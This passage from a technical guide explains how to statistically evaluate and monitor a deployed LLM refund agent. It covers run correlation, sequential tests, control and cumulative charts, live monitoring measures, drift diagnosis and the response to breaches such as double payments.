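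The ICC therefore depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. A refund agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, which the paper's guidelines would call poor reliability. Developers measuring an agent's consistency should look at σ_w² or pass^k instead.

Estimates of the ICC are also too high when there are few runs per task. The paper estimates σ_b² from the tasks' observed success rates, and chance variation in those rates adds about σ_w²/T to the estimate when each task has T runs. GPT-4o's ICC at level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. This bias explains most of the fall, which the researchers present as the estimate converging. Subtracting σ_w²/T from the estimate of σ_b² would remove the bias.

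The ICC is most useful for planning. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT)

If the developer can do 400 runs in total, the second term is the same however the runs are divided among tasks, but the first term shrinks as tasks are added. When σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This applies when the tasks are a sample of what customers will ask. If the developer only needs to know about the kettle task, all 400 runs should use that task.

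### Runs that are not independent

Most of these formulas treat each run as independent evidence, which often overstates how much the developer knows. GPT-5's FRAMES score of 77.3% comes from 3,200 runs. Treating them as independent gives an interval of 1.5 points either side. But the runs covered only 50 questions, so the interval Mustahsan and colleagues report is 8.5 points either side. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) therefore recommends computing intervals by resampling whole tasks, together with all their runs.

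Similar tasks can also succeed and fail together. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the third of the chosen agents succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, compared with 97 for the original. The gap is 2.9 standard deviations of the noise between runs on the same tasks, so the two agents very probably differ on those tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 code repositories. Treating each repository as one unit gave a one-sided p-value of 0.04, above the researchers' limit of 0.025, so the improvement might not carry over to other repositories.

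Results from live data depend on which users are in the sample. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, randomly split the records of 1,136 users of a business-analysis agent into two halves by user, and repeated this 4,000 times. The agent was the same for both halves, so any difference a test reported was a false alarm. A test that treated every turn of conversation as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits. Checking seven measures at once would alone cause this in about 28% of splits if the measures and turns were all independent. Most of the rest came from a few heavy users who could shift the results for a whole half. A test that grouped the turns by user and used adjusted limits gave false alarms in 4.5% of splits.

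In a test environment, runs often depend on each other because they share state, so *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives each run a fresh copy of its workspace. Putting twenty complaints into one conversation to save money also makes the runs dependent, because the agent can read how it handled the earlier ones. *CogArena* (2026), which runs psychology experiments on agents, notes that successive trials are less independent for agents than for people.

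If runs come in batches of b and any two runs in a batch have correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. With 300 runs in batches of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 300 runs then give about as much information as 103 independent ones. If no double payments occurred, the upper limit on their rate rises from 1% to roughly 3%.

Runs can still share outside influences when each starts with a fresh database. If the developer tests the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change the model provider makes overnight will look like an effect of the new prompt. Alternating between versions, or running them from one queue in random order, spreads such changes over both.

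Shared weaknesses also matter when one agent checks another. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to a second. When the two agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. For two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks, this much overlap means both fail on about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Hard tasks could explain some of the overlap, but using a different model for the second agent reduced it significantly, so the shared model was probably part of the cause.

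### Stopping early

If a developer checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as the difference looks significant, the false-alarm rate will exceed the intended 5%. With five evenly spaced checks, it rises to about 14%. Sequential tests account for repeated checks, so the developer can stop early and still keep the rate within 5%.

The oldest is Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Bhardwaj adapts to agents. Suppose an acceptable refund agent succeeds in at least 90% of runs, and the developer wants to catch any version at 80% or below. After each run, the test adds a number to a running total:

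success: log(0.8/0.9) = −0.118

failure: log(0.2/0.1) = +0.693

The developer allows a 5% chance of failing an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a 10% chance of passing one that succeeds 80% of the time. The agent passes when the total log-likelihood ratio, comparing 80% with 90%, falls to log(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, and fails when it rises to log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89. Starting from zero, twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. It takes about six successes to offset each failure.

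Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 102 for a fixed-size test with the same error rates. (Bhardwaj's worked example gives 52 and 34 runs, against 109 for the fixed test, but these numbers don't follow from the formulas in the paper.) At $5 a run, the low end of Bhardwaj's estimate for complex agents, Wald's test would save an average of about $240 per task. A pass doesn't prove that the agent succeeds 90% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 85% could pass or fail, and the test's stated error rates don't apply to it.

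Agents near the middle also take longest to judge, at about 80 runs on average in this example and occasionally far more. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) simulated an SPRT on a different kind of data. The average was between 24 and 42 observations, but the longest test took 384. A variant with a built-in maximum had similar error rates and never took more than 77, though its average was slightly higher when the answer was clear. The refund agent's developer should also set a maximum and treat any test that reaches it as inconclusive. According to *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), cutting an ideal SPRT short reduces its chance of detecting a real effect but doesn't increase false alarms.

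Newer methods use e-values, which work like the winnings from a series of bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks the results. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that companies already use such tests to decide on software releases. Bhardwaj and colleagues use one that doesn't require independent runs, only a limit on the chance of failure in the next run, given everything that has happened so far. The test therefore remains valid when runs depend on each other, but a database that carries over old refunds can still make the next run fail.

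Using more of the information in each run can also reduce the number of runs needed. Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* turns each trajectory into a set of numbers describing the tools, steps and output, and compares these "fingerprints" between versions. In experiments with five models and 7,605 runs, Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes where pass/fail results detected none. But a changed fingerprint may mean only that the agent now reads the policy before looking up the order. It is a good reason to run the goal check more often, but not enough on its own to reject the new version.

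## What should be monitored, and where should the limits lie?

Before release, the developer tests the refund agent on tasks whose correct end states are known. A live agent might handle 400 cases a day, and nobody has written down the right outcome for any of them. Staff can check a few, but for the rest the developer has to rely on signs that software can compute without the right answer.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortage of correct answers as a barrier to monitoring AI systems in general. The report, written for NIST, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. One of those papers notes that correct answers for live cases are often late, expensive or never available.

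### Live measures and what they can detect

| Measure | What it can detect | Known unknown it watches | Needs a correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a random sample of runs | Wrong refusals, wrong amounts, misleading messages | Customer's wording, refund policy | Yes |
| Forbidden changes, such as two payments for one item | A control that has failed | Refund service, age of order data | No |
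| Order of tool calls | Payments made blind, or a shift in how runs begin | Model sampling, saved notes | No |
| Repeated calls | Timeouts and loops | Refund service | No |
| Steps and cost | Loops, longer contexts, a changed model | Model sampling and version | No |
| Escalations | Customers waiting for staff unnecessarily | Model sampling, saved notes, customer's wording | Only to judge whether each one was right |
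| Tool errors | Expired logins, rate limits, new data formats | Refund service and other tools | No |

The measures marked "No" still need rules, such as one payment per broken item, but a single rule covers every case.

Suppose staff check a random 50 of the day's 400 runs against the policy and order records as they stood at the time of each run. If they add runs flagged by an alarm to this sample, the agent will look worse than it is, so the developer should count those separately. Random checks are a poor way to find rare events. If one run pays a customer twice, the sample has only a 12.5% chance of including it. Software should therefore compare every payment with the approved refunds.

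Measures that don't require knowing the correct answer can look normal while the agent fails. For example, an agent that turns down every customer makes few calls, costs little and never retries a payment. The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) includes a measure that helps detect this, which is total cost divided by the number of successes. If each of 400 runs costs 10 cents and 380 succeed, each success costs 10.5 cents. If only 190 succeed, each success costs 21 cents, although the cost per run hasn't changed. The developer has to estimate the number of successes from the checked sample.

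The total number of escalations can also mislead. CHAI separates reviews that a policy requires, escalations prompted by risk or uncertainty, and rescues after the agent has failed. At the shop, examples might be a claim above £100, an unclear complaint, and a £4 refund that staff have to correct. The total could stay at 60 a day while rescues rose from 5 to 20, if the other two kinds fell by a combined 15.

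Where staff approve refunds, the developer should monitor the staff too. The May 2026 revision of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. The aim is to guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. If staff approve every refund within three seconds, their approval is weak evidence that the refunds were right.

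Some failures barely appear in the logs. If a customer gives up after the agent asks a clarifying question, the log shows a short, inexpensive run with no errors. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* tells government agencies to give people ways to contest outcomes and suggests checking whether certain groups are not using the system.

### Limits by consequence

The limit on each measure should depend on how much harm a breach could do. The values below are invented for the shop.

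| Measure | Limit | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden change | None | Stop refunds and call a person |
| Success on checked runs | At least 90% over a week | Investigate, and pause if the rate is clearly lower |
| Identical calls in one run | Three | Stop the run and pass the case to staff |
| Opening calls, steps, cost, escalations | A band around the baseline | Read a sample of runs |
| Tool errors | A band for each tool | Check the tool |

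The developer should act on the first double payment, because the idempotency key is meant to make double payments impossible. A single case shows that this control has failed, and the next timeout could cause another. If the developer waited for a statistically significant number, more customers would be paid twice.

Checking a minimum success rate requires statistics. Suppose 322 of the week's 350 checked runs succeed, or 92%. The 95% interval runs from about 89% to 94%, so the true rate could be above or below the 90% minimum. The developer should decide beforehand what to do in this case. One reasonable choice is to keep the agent running and check more runs.

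High or low values for steps and cost are not wrong in themselves, so the developer sets a band around the accepted version's normal values. If runs average 6 model calls with a standard deviation of 2.7, the daily average over 400 runs has a standard deviation of 0.135. A band of three standard deviations either way runs from 5.6 to 6.4. But one run that loops for 100 calls raises the daily average by only 0.24, so the developer also needs a cap on the number of calls in each run.

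The January version of the IMDA framework likewise matches the response to the risk. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while more serious ones may halt the agent until a person reviews them. For a catastrophic malfunction, it suggests terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. It also recommends human approval before some unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The shop could do the same for unusually large refunds.

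### Published thresholds and local baselines

Official guidance is more specific about what to monitor than about where to set the limits. IMDA's January text suggests an alert when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls within a specified time, but lets the organisation choose the number of calls and the time window. Statement 38 requires agencies to monitor performance and drift against predefined metrics and to make sure operators know when, why and how to intervene, but it gives no values either.

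Rao and colleagues list baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, and some said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report also notes that monitoring depends heavily on the use case, so a standard threshold is unlikely to suit everyone.

CHAI's framework does list numbers from published studies, but it warns that they are "not universal pass/fail cut points". It tells organisations to calibrate thresholds to a local baseline and revisit them as the mix of cases changes. Several entries show why this warning matters:

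- For callers who hang up on a voice agent, CHAI rejects thresholds of 5% and 8% because the study cited for them didn't measure hang-ups.
- None of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark, so CHAI advises against using 60% as a target. The figure describes how those agents performed, not how safe an agent should be.
- Across 12 models, the rate of rule violations ranged from 0% to 62.8%. CHAI finds no support for a general limit of 10%, which at the shop would allow 40 violations a day.

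A local baseline can make a long-standing fault look normal. If the agent has wrongly refused 5% of valid claims since its release, a band around that rate will never raise an alarm. The shop should therefore use baselines for measures such as route and cost, but set limits on harm according to what it and its customers can accept.

### A control chart for the opening calls

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits around its usual value. Suppose the developer allows the refund agent to start by looking up the order and then reading the policy, or by reading the policy first. Over several weeks, 92% of runs start in one of these two ways. The other 8% might start with an escalation or a question to the customer.

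With 400 independent runs a day, chance alone gives the daily percentage a standard deviation of

σ = √(0.92 × 0.08 / 400) = 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points

The usual limits lie three standard deviations from the baseline:

lower limit = 92 − 3 × 1.36 = 87.9%

upper limit = 92 + 3 × 1.36 = 96.1%

A day with 355 accepted openings (88.75%) is within the limits, and a day with 348 (87%) triggers an alarm. A rate above the upper limit can also indicate a problem. If 98% of runs suddenly start with an accepted pair, the agent may have stopped escalating when customers ask for a person.

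An unchanged agent will fall below the lower limit on about one day in 480. With twenty such charts, the developer would get a false alarm about every 24 days. Limits at two standard deviations would detect smaller changes, but twenty charts would then produce at least one false alarm on nearly half of all days. IMDA's January text warns about alert fatigue, where people receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention.

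False alarms will be more frequent if the daily rate varies for ordinary reasons, such as different complaints at weekends. If its real standard deviation is 2 points, not 1.36, the rate will fall below 87.9% about once every 50 days. The developer should calculate the standard deviation from several weeks of live data and use that figure if it is larger than the formula's. The same data will also give a better baseline than a single day's estimate, which could easily be 2 or 3 points out.

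A smaller shop needs wider limits or longer periods. With 40 runs a day, the lower limit would be 79%, so the developer would do better to plot weekly totals.

### Slow drift and cumulative charts

A daily chart is good at detecting sudden, large changes. If the share of accepted openings falls from 92% to 90% and stays there, most days will still lie within the limits. A cumulative chart can detect this sooner because it adds up small shortfalls:

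S today = max(0, S yesterday + 91 − today's percentage)

The reference value, 91, is halfway between the 92% baseline and the 90% that the developer wants to detect. S rises on days below 91% and falls on days above it, but never below zero. The developer investigates when S reaches 5.

| Day | Accepted openings | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 90.0% | 3.0 |
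| 5 | 90.5% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 89.0% | 5.5 |

No day comes near the daily limit of 87.9%, but the cumulative chart triggers an alarm on day 6. The next table compares the approximate average wait for an alarm after a lasting change in the true rate.

| True rate | Daily chart (lower limit) | Cumulative chart |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (no change) | 480 days | 700 days |
| 91% | 57 days | 21 days |
| 90% | 12 days | 6 days |
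| 85% | 1 day | 1 day |

The cumulative chart detects small changes faster and with fewer false alarms. However, it can't show whether a change matters, and an agent can drift for a good reason.

Updating the baseline automatically can hide drift. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, describes five levels of maturity for organisations that run agents, and those at the highest level continuously recalibrate their baselines from live data. Suppose the shop uses the average of the previous 30 days as its baseline, and the share of accepted openings falls by 0.1 points a day. After three months the share has fallen by 9 points, but it is typically about 1.6 points below the moving baseline, well inside the daily limits. A fixed baseline, which somebody has to change deliberately, avoids this problem.

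### Is it enough to watch the first two calls?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* proposes a simpler monitor. The developer runs the agent several times on each type of task to establish a reference sequence of tools. In live use, software compares the first two tool calls of each run with the reference. If they differ, it sends the run to a person or retries it.

This check takes little work, because the software compares only two tool names and nobody has to know the right answer. The refund agent's first two calls normally just read data, so the software can stop an unusual run before the agent pays anyone.

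The evidence that the monitor would catch failures is weak. The proposal relies on early differences that are no more common than such short runs would produce anyway, and a difference isn't necessarily a failure. The paper also claims that a run that departs from the reference is nearly three times more likely to fail, but it doesn't report testing this on individual runs. Its tools were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many failures the monitor would catch with real customers. Rao and colleagues say that validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still at an early stage.

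Even if the threefold risk were right, most failures would still come from runs that begin normally. If 8% of runs have an unusual opening and are three times as likely to fail, their share of all failures is

(0.08 × 3) / (0.08 × 3 + 0.92) = 21%

The shop would review 32 runs a day and find about a fifth of the failures. The other failures happen later in the run, or in details that tool names don't show. An agent can look up the order and read the policy, then refund £4 instead of the correct amount, pay twice after a timeout, or pay correctly but tell the customer that the refund failed. The monitor would also miss a lookup of order A137 instead of A173, because it doesn't compare order numbers.

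Automatically restarting the agent after two reads is harmless, but restarting it after a payment could cause a second payment. The developer should also record the opening of the first attempt. If the software retries until the opening matches the expected one, every run in the log of final attempts will begin correctly, however much the agent has changed.

Checking the opening is a useful early warning, but the developer also needs to check every payment and a sample of end states.

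### Why a new route needs review

Suppose the shop's telephone staff start issuing refunds for broken items. Some customers phone and also write to the agent, which looks up the order, sees the refund, tells the customer and stops. It doesn't read the policy because it has nothing left to decide. If 5% of runs follow this route, the share of accepted openings falls from 92% to about 87%, below the lower limit, even though the agent is acting correctly.

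It is better to apply the goal check to a sample of runs on the new route than to count these runs as failures. If 60 runs all pass, the failure rate on that route is probably below 5%, and the developer may decide to add the route to the accepted openings. If the developer counted the runs as failures, the obvious fix would be to force the agent to read the policy every time, which would make customers wait longer and benefit nobody. CHAI's measure of how much work an agent completes on its own similarly allows for "a set of acceptable plans rather than a single canonical path".

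The agent can keep using this route during the review because the route changes nothing in the database. But a new route in which the agent paid customers without reading the policy would break a rule about the order of actions, so the developer should stop it at once, even if the first few customers turned out to be eligible.

### What has changed: the agent, its users, its tools or its model?

An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but not why. Two kinds of record help narrow down the cause. The first lists the prompt, model, tools, policy and surrounding software behind each run. The second contains the results of a fixed set of tasks, which the developer repeats every night in an unchanging copy of the shop to see how the agent behaves when customers and data stay the same.

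| Fixed tasks | Live runs | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Changed | Customers, live data and live tools |
| Changed | Changed | The latest change in the version records or, if there is none, the model provider |
| Changed | Same as before | The test shop, or a kind of task that few customers currently bring |

The fixed tasks need enough repetitions to detect small falls in the rate. With 20 tasks run five times each, one night's results can reveal a fall from 92% only if it is roughly 8 points or more. A week of results can reveal a fall of about 3 points.

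The overall rate can change when customers send a different mix of complaints, even if the agent treats each kind exactly as before. For example, if 95% of runs on clear complaints start with an accepted pair, compared with 80% on vague ones, a larger share of vague complaints will lower the overall rate.

| Mix of complaints | Accepted openings overall |
|---|---|
| 80% clear, 20% vague | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92% |
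| 60% clear, 40% vague | 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89% |

A new complaints form that encourages short messages could cause this shift. The cumulative chart would probably trigger an alarm within a few days, and the developer would find the explanation by plotting clear and vague complaints separately.

If the mix of complaints hasn't changed, the developer can give the agent last month's customer messages with a copy of today's data and tools. If the new behaviour appears, the data or tools probably caused it. If it doesn't, the developer can try this week's messages in the old test shop.

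A model provider can change a model without notice, in which case the version records will not show the change. *Agentic drift*, an IBM article by Mirza, gives a hypothetical example. An agent plans two separate cable routes for a telephone network. After a model update, it answers faster because it no longer checks that the routes are fully separate. The company's regular tests reveal the problem because they check the agent's steps as well as its final answer. The article gives no data on how often this happens or how reliably such tests detect it.

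Version records are most useful when the developer makes one change at a time. If a new prompt and a new model go live on the same day, the date of the alarm can't show which one caused it. The May revision of the IMDA framework adds recommendations on managing changes, because a small change can have a disproportionately large effect in a complex system. AWS recommends comparing prompt versions before moving customers to the new one.

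The developer can also keep a random 10% of customers on the old version for a while. Both versions then face the same mix of customers, data and tools, so a difference between them must come from the new version or from chance. At 400 runs a day, two weeks would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3.4 percentage points. This isn't suitable if the old version has a dangerous fault.

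### Responding to a breach

After a double payment, the shop should disable the refund tool but can let the agent keep looking up orders and passing cases to staff. Someone also has to find the runs that were under way when refunds stopped, because a customer may already have been refunded while her case is still open.

Pausing creates almost 17 hours of staff work a day if 250 of the 400 daily runs end in a refund and each refund takes an employee four minutes. That is worthwhile when the agent is paying people twice, but not when a few more runs than usual have started with a question. At AWS's highest level of maturity, software automatically quarantines agents that behave unusually. The shop should reserve automatic quarantine for forbidden changes, or a false alarm on a route chart could stop all refunds.

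When a route or cost alarm goes off, the developer should first investigate, starting with whether the measure still works. For example, if an update renames the policy tool in the logs, every run will seem to have skipped the policy. If the measure works, the developer can compare runs from before and after the change to find where they first differ.

If the agent sometimes pays before reading the policy, the developer can withhold the refund tool until the model has received both the order and the policy. This stops the agent from paying too early but leaves it free to read either one first or to ask a question. Prescribing the whole route would also prevent early payments, but the agent could no longer adapt when staff had already issued the refund. Lowering the temperature is similarly blunt. It cut one coding agent's successes by about a third without making its scores steadier.

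If the variation comes from a vague instruction such as "escalate unusual cases", the developer should make the instruction more exact. But if it comes from an unclear customer request, it is better to let the agent ask what the customer wants. Forcing it to always choose a refund would make its behaviour more regular, but some customers would not get the replacement they wanted.

The remaining option is to revise the baseline. The developer should do this only if the new behaviour will last and the checked sample shows that the agent still meets its minimum success rate, not just because the alarms have become annoying. The developer should enter the date, the reason and the approver's name in the variability register, then calculate the new baseline from runs made after the behaviour changed. That may take several weeks, and staff should check more end states until the new limits are ready.
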